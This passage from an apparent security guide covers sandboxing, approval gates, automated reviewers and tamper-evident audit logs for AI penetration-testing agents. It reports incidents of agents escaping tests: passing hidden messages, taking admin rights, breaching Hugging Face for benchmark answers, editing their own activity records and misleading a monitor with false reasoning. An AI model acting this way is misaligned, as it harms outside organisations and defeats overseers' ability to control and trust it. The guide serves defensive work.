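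Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company and the names matched. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its error, but it carried on in most reruns from that part of the transcript.

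Telling the models they were offline probably made matters worse, since it gave them a reason to treat every machine they reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks an accurate prompt might have changed their behaviour, but it is more confident that the incidents would not have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that did have working restrictions. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well models write exploits, with reduced safeguards. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access. To let them install software, OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, an internally hosted package service that could download files from the internet.

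OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the trouble began in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately in training runs started leaving messages for one another in Artifactory and found a way to reach the internet through it. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service, and by 4 July their heavy use had knocked it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, tightened access and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

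The next day agents got through again, using a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. On 9 July one agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound rules blocked that attempt, but the agent then got around them by going through Artifactory, which was a permitted service.

The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might have solutions. They got into its systems using credentials that users had accidentally made public and flaws they found in those systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private code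 repositories.

Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a smaller part. Agents also attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator access to one cluster of machines. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and reported no effect on its customers' data.

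Two design weaknesses helped the agents. Artifactory had wider network access than the agents it served, so they used it to reach the internet. Many workloads also shared one Artifactory credential, which agents used to exchange messages and then as a first step towards administrator rights. Separate credentials with narrow permissions would have made this harder, but would not have fixed the flaws in the software.

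OpenAI has since barred its high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, except for a tightly controlled source of stored web content. Model-generated code in these workloads must run in virtual machines. One layer of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and a second, independent layer protects the cluster. Neither an agent nor a compromised service should be able to change these controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the support services, and it removed Artifactory from the affected environment.

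### Testing the boundary before each run

Irregular's environments had an open connection that nobody had noticed, while OpenAI had considered a connection through Artifactory acceptable. Someone reading the configuration might have missed both problems. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every internet path before its evaluations would have exposed the fault sooner.

For the clinic's booking site, the firm could run the agent in a microVM and keep the gateway and credentials on another machine. It would then turn the written scope into settings and test each one.

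| Line in the scope | Technical limit | Test before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Staging copy: free | Outbound rules allow its listed address | The microVM can open the staging page |
| Live site: approval, 22:00 to 05:00 | The gateway opens the route for one approved call, with a token that expires when the test ends or at 05:00 | A sample call without approval fails, and so does an expired token |
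| Payment provider: forbidden | Neither the microVM nor the staging server has a route to it | Both fail to reach a server that the firm owns on the internet |
| Tools from the firm's mirror only | The mirror holds approved copies and has no internet connection | The mirror fails to reach the same outside server |

The firm uses its own outside server for the last two tests because, if the block had failed, a test against the payment provider would reach a target that the scope forbids. A test against a different server would miss any special exception for the provider, so the firm also has to check that the rules contain none.

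If any connection that should be blocked succeeds, the agent doesn't start. The firm repeats the tests before every run, since a new tool or a repaired server can reopen a route. OpenAI warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to create such a gap. Codex includes a command that runs a chosen program inside its sandbox, which makes simple checks like these easy to automate.

The agent's instructions should describe the network accurately. They should tell the agent to treat any unlisted machine as real and out of bounds, and to stop if it reaches one. Telling the agent that it is offline does not close any connection, so the firm must not count that statement as a safeguard.

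A penetration-testing agent may also attack the sandbox, since its job is to find weaknesses. The firm should install updates promptly, remove features that the test doesn't need, and include the mirror and the gateway in its own security tests. OpenAI is developing tools that use its models to look for ways through its defences. The firm could similarly have an agent attack a spare copy of the sandbox that holds no client data or working credentials, with a second network barrier around it in case the agent breaks out.

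## Deciding which actions need approval

The sandbox blocks all access to the payment provider, but the contract allows tests on the clinic's live site if somebody approves each one. An approval gate holds each tool call of this kind until a person or an automated reviewer allows it. Building the gate is fairly simple, but keeping approvals meaningful is much harder when agents make thousands of calls a day.

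### From request to decision

*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a gate for agents that run on a developer's own computer. Its written rules return "allow", "deny" or "ask", and a call marked "ask" waits for the user. In a test of 14 calls, the rules gave the intended answer for 13 and took less than a millisecond per call. The other call, a command to delete a temporary folder, should have gone to the user, but the gate blocked it because a ban meant to protect the whole disk also matched the folder's path.

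For a test on the clinic's live site, the approver might receive a card like this:

```
action:     run exploit booking-07, one attempt
requester:  security firm's test lead
target:     www.booking.example (192.0.2.20), live site
arguments:  read one dummy record, write nothing
file:       booking-07, fingerprint 9f2c41...
effect:     shows whether the flaw exposes records;
            may slow bookings for about a minute
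undo:       restart the booking service; nobody can
            take back a real record if one appears
expires:    8 December, 22:40
```

Many real approval prompts don't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 incident reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

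The gateway should fill in the card from the call itself, because a hijacked or mistaken agent may describe a harmful action as harmless. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) proposes a design for confining coding agents that shows reviewers the agent's stated purpose but never uses it to authorise a call. Software can copy the target and arguments exactly, but it can't reliably work out the effect or how to undo it. For the clinic, the firm's testers would have to write those two entries on the card for each exploit and check them on the staging copy.

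### Binding an approval to one call

An approval gives no protection if the agent can get one command approved and then run another. The usual safeguard is a hash, a short fingerprint of some data that changes if any part of the data changes. The gateway stores the proposed call and computes a hash of its target, arguments, expiry time and a single-use number, and the approver's device signs the hash. Before running the call, the gateway checks that the signature matches and that the approval is unused. The hash also has to cover the contents of any exploit file the command uses, or the agent could rewrite the file after approval without changing the command.

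*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests this kind of design. A gateway that the agent can't reach prepares the card, the approver's phone signs the hash, and the gateway runs only the call it stored. Across 27,108 scripted trials, the design prevented an attacker from swapping the call, reusing an approval or using it for more than the approver had agreed to. All three attacks worked every time when approvals were not tied to a call. The phone added no measurable protection over a trusted confirmation on the same computer, so a small firm could start without one.

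The rules for failed and edited calls need settling in advance. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a failed call still uses up its approval. This makes sense for exploits, because a failed attempt may have changed something and the approver should look again before a second one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some agent frameworks let the approver edit a call. The edited version needs its own hash.

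An approval has to expire because the facts behind it change. The clinic's engineer may be on hand to restart the site at 22:30 but not at 04:00. If nobody answers a request before its deadline, the gateway should refuse it. Otherwise an agent could get any action approved by asking while the approver slept, and a fault in the messaging system would let every request through. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent follows this principle when it runs without a user interface, ending the session if its automated reviewer keeps blocking actions and there is nobody to ask.

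Refusing by default can block a lot of legitimate work. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced Claude Code's reviewer with a stronger model, which declined to give a verdict on any of the 197 requests that reached its second stage. Claude Code counts a missing verdict as a block. With the stronger model, it approved 1 of 24 forbidden actions, down from 10, but blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23. An operator should therefore track how many refusals result from a missing answer and name a deputy for the hours when the main approver is away.

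### How much a person can review

Suppose a security company runs ten agents that each make 400 tool calls a day, and a careful decision takes three minutes.

- **Approving everything:** 4,000 calls × 3 minutes = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours a day. That would occupy 25 people full time.
- **Approving the riskiest 3%:** 120 calls × 3 minutes = 360 minutes, or six hours a day. One person could do it.

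The saving depends on how well the sorting picks out the 3% of calls sent for approval. If ten of the day's calls are dangerous and the sorting sends only nine of them to the approver, the tenth runs at once, however carefully the approver reviews the 120 calls received. The share of dangerous calls stopped is the share that reaches the approver multiplied by the share of those the approver refuses, so if these are 90% and 80%, the gate stops 72%. This percentage doesn't reflect how much harm each call could do. A single missed call that uses a leaked password to copy the clinic's patient database could far outweigh the benefit of stopping the other nine.

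Flagging more calls catches more of the dangerous ones but adds work. The fast first stage of Anthropic's reviewer flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage rechecked the flagged calls, the reviewer flagged only 0.4% of harmless calls but missed 17% of dangerous ones. If nearly all of the 4,000 calls are harmless, a person checking every false alarm would spend 17 hours a day with the first stage alone, or 48 minutes with both stages.

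A good sandbox also reduces the reviewing load, because actions inside it can run without approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of its Codex agent, in which only 720 of 10,000 actions needed to leave the sandbox. At that rate the ten agents would produce 288 requests a day, which would still take more than 14 hours to read carefully.

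### What people do with approval prompts

Few people spend the ideal three minutes on each decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each and blocked 60% of the actions that overstepped the request.

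People become less likely to refuse a dangerous action as they see more approval prompts. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated reviewer. Even so, the decline within sessions is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit.

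In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This is only limited evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Many users also avoid some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands.

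In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. About 48% of survey respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which supports letting routine reads run without approval. The paper also cites earlier studies which found that Android users paid limited attention to permissions and had limited understanding of them.

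People who are careful in other work are not always careful when approving an agent's actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often. The sample was not representative, but the results give a security firm reason not to assume that its best code reviewers will be good at approving actions.

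An attacker can exploit fatigue by flooding the approver with requests. Flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against the hash-bound design in *Approve What, Exactly?* with a simulated human approver. The gateway can limit the number of pending requests per agent and pause any agent that exceeds the limit.

However, fewer prompts don't always improve decisions. Another group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only 40% of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually said yes when the assistant asked. A short simulation with consumer tasks may not predict how security staff behave, but it shows the risk of marking everything "ask" and leaving the hard decisions for later.

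*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and examined five commercial agents in spring and early summer 2026. The commercial agents often made users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely inspect or control. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without asking, because a model had inferred the user's consent from the request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool or revoking access to it. Before relying on an approval setting for a live system, an operator should test whether it always prompts.

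### How automated reviewers decide

Codex and Claude Code can both send approval requests to a second AI model. In Codex, this feature is called Auto-review and covers requests to leave the sandbox. A separate agent considers what the user wanted, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, it approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the feature has nothing to review if the operator has switched off approval requests.

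Claude Code's auto mode applies fixed rules first. File reads and edits inside the project run without review, while shell commands and most other actions go to the two-stage reviewer. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes it harder for the agent to persuade the reviewer to approve an action, or for instructions hidden in a web page to reach the reviewer. But the reviewer may not be able to tell where a target came from. If the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't check whether a search returned that number or the agent made it up.

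These reviewers are now widely used. Auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Published error rates vary enormously with the test. The table gives the share of dangerous or forbidden actions that each product's reviewer let through.

| Test | Claude Code | Codex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
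| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | Not tested | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested | Anthropic |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not tested | Anthropic |
| Artificial cases of an agent overstepping | Not tested | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | Not tested | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
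| Actions outside a scope that nobody had stated | 54% | 93% | Yang and colleagues |
| The same actions after researchers stated the scope | 8% | 20–26% | Yang and colleagues |

The companies' own tests mostly used actions that look dangerous in themselves. Yang and colleagues used ordinary commands aimed at the wrong target, which is closer to the main risk in authorised security testing. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent chose a colleague's files, and the reviewer approved the deletion. When the request specified the user's own files, the reviewer blocked the same command. Of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool output. Switching to a stronger model from the same company did not reliably help.

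The benchmark left the scope vague on purpose, so the 54% and 93% are not estimates for everyday use. The improvement after stating the scope is more useful. For the clinic, the firm should give the reviewer the signed scope file along with the agent's request. The agents also behaved better with the rules stated, proposing no action outside the scope in 384 repeat runs.

Some errors remained because the reviewer gave weight to the wrong things. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 forbidden actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect looked small or reversible. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but treated a vague remark such as "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent. The gateway should therefore run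 its fixed scope check before any model assesses the risk.

Attackers can also target the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it doesn't guarantee security. Auto-review also never checks what happens inside the sandbox. In a comparison that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference probably came from the agents, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode.

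### Which calls still go to a person

A person gets involved when the automated reviewer keeps refusing. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops a run after repeated denials. Anthropic's reviewer should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

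These triggers depend on the reviewer detecting a problem. If it is confident but wrong, the call never reaches a person, so the operator also needs a fixed list of calls that always do. Similarly, Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and OpenAI tells its security customers to add human oversight for higher-risk work. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports the same advice for high-impact actions. The clinic should send every exploit run on its live site to a person, even if an automated reviewer would approve it.

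### Two reviewers

Organisations often require two people to approve their most dangerous actions. If each misses 10% of dangerous calls and their errors are unrelated, both miss only 1%. If the errors tend to coincide, the benefit shrinks. For two reviewers who each miss a share *p*, with a correlation of *r* between their errors, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%. With *r* at 1, the second reviewer adds nothing.

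Two AI reviewers may not be much safer than one, because their errors may be strongly correlated. Two copies of one model share their training, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the other. Models from different companies can also make the same mistake if they lack the same fact. When Yang and colleagues asked nine models to judge the same actions without telling them the scope, even the setting that best separated permitted from forbidden actions let through 29% of the forbidden ones. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, notes that Codex's reviewer belongs to the same model family as the agent it checks, and cites data in which AI code reviewers left fewer comments on work from their own product. This is only weak evidence, since that work may have had fewer faults.

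One reply is that an operator can make AI reviewers differ on purpose by choosing different models and giving them different information. Some evidence supports this, since two models tested by Yang and colleagues evidently don't fail for all the same reasons. When the researchers added tool output and details of the target without stating the scope, Claude Sonnet 5 went from approving 80% of forbidden actions to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna went from 36% to 53%.

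Defenders of AI review can also point out that human reviewers can make the same mistake. The same misleading card can fool two engineers at the end of a long shift, and if one can see that the other has already approved, the second approval may be a formality. Fatigue, at least, doesn't affect an AI reviewer. In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode's performance didn't change with session length.

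In that test, an inattentive person also added little to an AI reviewer. Auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the two kinds of reviewer tended to fail on the same cases. A rested approver who sees a few well-explained requests might do much better, but the study didn't test that. It also didn't compare two AI reviewers with two people, so the claim that people make the better pair is plausible but unproven.

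For exploits on the live site, the firm could require one approval from its own test lead, who understands the exploit, and one from the clinic's engineer, who knows whether the night's backup has finished. Each should decide without seeing the other's answer. Requiring two people for all 120 calls in the earlier example would double the work to 12 hours a day, so the firm should keep this rule for the few calls that could harm patients.

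### Approving an action, a plan or an engagement

An approver can also decide on more than one call at a time.

| Approval covers | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The approver sees the exact target and arguments | Many prompts, and little view of where the calls are leading |
| A plan | The approver can judge the purpose and order of the steps | The agent may need to change course after the first result |
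| A whole engagement | Almost no interruptions | The approver agrees before anyone knows what the agent will find |

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. They may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the plan's design, but the rejections show that people read plans closely enough to object. A plan also reveals risky combinations of steps that look harmless one by one.

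A penetration test plan can't list every command in advance, but it can set limits, such as which flaw the agent will test, on which server and with how many attempts. The gateway can store those limits under a hash, as it does for a single call, and send any action that would exceed them back to the approver.

Approval of a whole engagement works best as an outer limit on what the agent may do. The clinic's signed scope already sets that limit, and it covers most of the staging work without further approval prompts. Each exploit on the live site should still need its own approval, because conditions there change from night to night. The operator also needs to be able to withdraw a broad approval. Michael and Roesner found that users who gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder could not revoke it within that session, and that an old session kept its access when reopened.

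### When to act first and review afterwards

Waiting for approval can cause harm. If an intruder is copying patient records from the live site at 03:00, a ten-minute wait for the engineer could expose thousands of people. Acting before approval is justified if the delay would probably do more damage than a mistaken response, and if the response is narrow, easy to reverse and confined to systems whose owner agreed to it in advance.

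Blocking the intruder's address for 15 minutes could meet those conditions. At worst, it would cut off a few patients who share that address. Shutting down the whole booking site would be harder to justify, and wiping the server could destroy evidence as well as data. Attacking the machine the intruder is using would never qualify, because that machine belongs to someone else, quite possibly another victim.

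The clinic's current scope requires approval for every firewall change on the live site, so the agent could use this exception only if the clinic signed it beforehand. The exception should specify the trigger, the one permitted response and its time limit. The gateway would apply the block, phone the engineer at once and refuse any extension or wider block until the engineer answered. The gateway should also cap how often the agent can use the exception in a night, like Podala Narasimha's circuit breaker for failed repairs. Otherwise, an agent that misreads ordinary traffic as an attack could block one group of patients after another until morning.

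## Recording requester, target and output

Suppose the clinic learns in late January that someone copied patient records from its live site on the night of 8 December, while the security firm was testing it. An investigator has to find out whether the firm's agent or a real intruder took the records. Asking the agent's model may not help. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the malicious package it had published on PyPI, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see them. The investigator has to rely on the audit log, which records each tool call with its requester, target and result.

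### What an investigator has to reconstruct

The log has to name the person behind each call. If ten agents share one account, every entry has the same name and the investigator can't tell the agents apart. In the system that Malik and colleagues built at Microsoft, every operation carries the login token of the person who started the work, the agent's own identity and the circumstances, such as the incident that prompted the job. They say this record built confidence in the agents inside the company. But the person must have an active session, which causes trouble after hours, and the design doesn't fully cover cases where one agent acts on another's output. A log for several agents should therefore list the whole chain of delegation, from the person through each agent to the call.

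The agent and model versions belong in the record too. If a fault later turns up in one version, the operator can find every call that version made.

The record should also identify the scope file in force at the time, preferably by its hash. Otherwise, somebody could widen the scope later and claim that it had always covered the call.

The target needs two fields, one for the name in the request and one for the address the call reached. In the tests where a fictional company shared its name with a real one, a log of names alone would have looked normal. The address has to come from the gateway or the network equipment, since the agent may be wrong about where its traffic went.

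The investigator needs the call's exact arguments and the hash of any file it used. A summary such as "tested the booking form" could describe sending one harmless request or copying the whole database. The log must also record who approved the call and what they saw when they approved it. It should record denied calls in the same detail, because repeated attempts to reach a forbidden target may be the first sign of a hijacked agent.

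Finally, the record must include the output, or a hash of it, and the times when the agent requested the call and when the call started and ended. All the machines must have synchronized clocks. If the gateway's clock is two minutes slow, a call may appear to have run before its approval.

### One complete record

This is the record for the exploit on the clinic's live site, with invented hashes.

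```
record:          1482
times (UTC):     8 December 2026, asked 22:30:12,
                 started 22:33:41, ended 22:33:58
requester:       security firm's test lead
delegation:      test lead > planning agent > exploit agent
agent:           exploit agent, version 3.2, run 7
model:           Claude Mythos 5.2, Red Team Access
scope:           file signed 4 December, hash 61be07...
                 entry: live site, run exploit, needs approval
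target named:    www.booking.example
target reached:  192.0.2.20, port 443, no redirect
tool:            run_exploit
arguments:       file=booking-07 attempts=1
                 read=one-dummy-record write=none
exploit file:    hash 9f2c41...
approval:        test lead 22:31:05
                 clinic's duty engineer 22:33:40
                 both signed call hash c7d210...
result:          finished, one dummy record returned
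output:          hash 4ab93e..., in encrypted store,
                 delete on 17 January 2027
previous hash:   b09a5d...
this hash:       e4f28c...
```

The gateway should write a shorter entry, with the request and the approvals, before it runs the call. If it can't write that entry, the call should not run. An investigator who finds an early entry with no matching result will know that something interrupted the call and that its effect on the live site is unknown.

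### How a hash chain exposes changes

Somebody who wants to hide a mistake may edit the log. A hash chain makes the edit detectable by including each record's hash in the calculation of the next one:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, record i is the text of the record and h(i) is the hash stored with it. The firm could use the hash of the signed scope file as the starting value, h(0). The gateway hashes h(0) together with the first record to get h(1), then hashes h(1) together with the second record to get h(2), and so on. Each hash therefore depends on every record before it.

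Suppose a log has four records, and the second is for a call that returned 40 patients' records. Someone changes the output in that record to "one dummy record". A checker then recalculates the chain from the start. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Hash stored at the time | Hash recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2, edited | b09a | 33d7 |
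| 3 | e4f2 | 9a60 |
| 4 | 518d | c2fb |

The second record no longer matches its stored hash. Replacing that hash with 33d7 doesn't hide the edit, because the third record's hash depended on the old value, b09a. The person has to replace every hash from the second record onwards.

Anyone with write access can do that, because the hash function is public. The rewritten log would then be consistent and end in c2fb. The firm can defend against this by regularly giving the latest hash to somebody outside the firm. If the clinic received 518d by email that night, the rewritten log can't match it. The emailed hash also exposes a deletion at the end of the log, which would leave the remaining chain intact. Records written since the last email aren't protected in this way, so the firm should send the hash often, and certainly after each test on the live site.

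A chain can't reveal a record that was false when the gateway wrote it, or a call that never passed through the gateway. It also doesn't stop anyone from destroying the log.

The operator therefore has to store the log where the agent can't write to it. In AISI's tests, one agent edited its earlier activity on GitHub to make it look harmless. The gateway should be able to add records but not change or delete them, and neither the agent nor the testers should control the account that owns the storage. The same rule should apply to human reviewers. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a tamper-proof log records each time one of its approved reviewers opens a customer's retained conversation, and the reviewer can't suppress or change the entry.

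### Sentinel-RL's ledger and the NIST controls

Sentinel-RL, the research system for security operations centres, keeps an append-only, cryptographically signed ledger. According to Vallabhaneni and colleagues, the ledger records a hash of the network's state, the chosen action, the version of the decision-making policy, its confidence, the evidence cited and the time. A separate approval log identifies the analyst behind every executed action. Risk officers who assessed the system before deployment repeatedly called the ledger its most critical asset.

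The state and the evidence are useful additions for defensive work. If the clinic's agent blocks an address at 03:00 under the emergency exception, an investigator will want to see both the block and the traffic that triggered it.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues don't explain how the ledger would reveal a missing record. A signature shows who wrote a record and whether anyone has changed it since, but a deleted record leaves no signature to check. The ledger also needs to chain its records or number them consecutively. The paper reports no attempt to tamper with the ledger.

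They map the ledger to the audit controls AU-2 and AU-12 and the incident-handling control IR-4 in Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue's other audit controls matter just as much here.

| Control | What it requires | In the clinic test |
|---|---|---|
| AU-2 | Choose which events to log, and review the choice | Every tool call, approval and denial |
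| AU-3 | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | The fields in record 1482 |
| AU-6 | Review the records regularly for unusual activity | A named person reads them each morning |
| AU-9 | Protect the records from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | Separate storage, with a hash chain |
| AU-11 | Keep the records long enough to support later investigations | A deletion date for each kind of data |
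| AU-12 | Make the systems generate the chosen records | The gateway writes an entry before each call |

An organisation could satisfy AU-2 and AU-12 with an excellent log that nobody opens.

### What Anthropic found when it searched its transcripts

Something similar happened at Anthropic. It had kept transcripts of its models' cybersecurity tests, but according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), apart from some high-risk evaluations, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic began a much larger search, and by the next day it had found three incidents of its own.

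| Search | Transcripts | Result | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 | Three incidents, the earliest from April | About three months for the earliest |
| August | A set that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January | About seven months |
| After the fourth incident | 481 million scanned, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million | The same four, and no others of similar or worse severity | |

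Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations from the July search, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI's security systems, however, removed the malicious package after about an hour.

The July search relied on an AI agent to go through the transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the missed set only while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched far more widely, including training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan flagged the 2% of transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude read those. Reading them at three minutes each would have taken people 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person. Three minutes is optimistic, because the runs behind the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

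The widest search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but this was a lenient test of the method because Anthropic designed the search after it knew what those incidents looked like. The first scan could have missed an incident that left no public address in the transcript. A log field for the target actually reached would make this kind of search much easier, because the operator could list every call that went outside the approved addresses.

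#### Who reads the log, and what they see

An agent's false explanation can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested whether the monitor it uses to check transcripts afterwards would have caught its three July incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But written reasoning can also help detection. The monitor caught the internal research model's attack largely because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. The operator should therefore keep an agent's explanations in the log but in a separate field, so that a reviewer can judge the actions first without them.

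A log can't stop an hour-long attack if nobody reads it until the next morning. Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

The clinic test is small enough that the test lead could read every record from the live site each morning, while software checks the rest for unlisted addresses, missing approvals and broken hashes. The clinic's engineer should then compare the firm's log with the clinic's own server log. Every request from the firm's addresses should match one of the firm's records, and a request with no match may mean that the agent bypassed the gateway.

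This comparison would also help the investigator in January. If the server log shows that the patient records left at 23:10 for an address the firm has never used, and the firm's log has no matching call, the evidence points to an intruder. This isn't proof, because an agent that had escaped the sandbox could have used somebody else's machine.

### The log as a target

A detailed log of a penetration test is worth stealing, because it may contain the exploit, passwords the agent found and any patient records that appeared by accident.

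The firm can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive material out of the main log. Record 1482 contains only hashes of the exploit and the output, while the files are in an encrypted store that few people can open. The gateway can log a placeholder instead of a password. Because the chain covers the output's hash rather than the output, the firm can delete the output on schedule without breaking the chain.

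An attacker can recover a short, predictable output, such as a phone number, from its hash by hashing every possible number until one matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key is stored separately from the hashes.

Deleting output also limits later investigations. The firm deletes the output of record 1482 on 17 January, so the investigator who arrives in late January can read that the call returned one dummy record but can't inspect the data. If the clinic kept a copy, the hash can prove that it is the original. The incident that Anthropic missed for about seven months is a reason to keep the small fields, such as the target and arguments, for a year or more, though the bulky and dangerous outputs can be deleted much sooner.

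### Retention and privacy

The provider has a separate reason to keep data, because it can detect some attacks only by comparing many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works, or divide an intrusion among several accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which one agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Screening each request separately could easily miss such a pattern.

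Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero data retention. It then deletes them automatically unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. By default, no employee can read them, and people can review them only through a controlled process, for example after a flag.

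Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives some of their reasons. A company that adds a supplier with access to sensitive data has to notify its own customers and revise contracts. Strict rules may also limit who can see material such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, so a reviewer at Anthropic may not be allowed to read it even to clear a false alarm.

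#### The Cyber Verification Program's terms

Anthropic waives the programme's retention requirement for organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. These organisations can use every model in the programme with zero retention, but only for internal work.

Testing the clinic's site counts as external work, so the security firm can't rely on that exception. The programme's rules don't set their own retention period, but the 30-day policy applies to the Mythos model in record 1482. The firm should tell the clinic about this before the test, because any patient record the agent reads will reach Anthropic as part of the conversation.

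#### Storage under the customer's control

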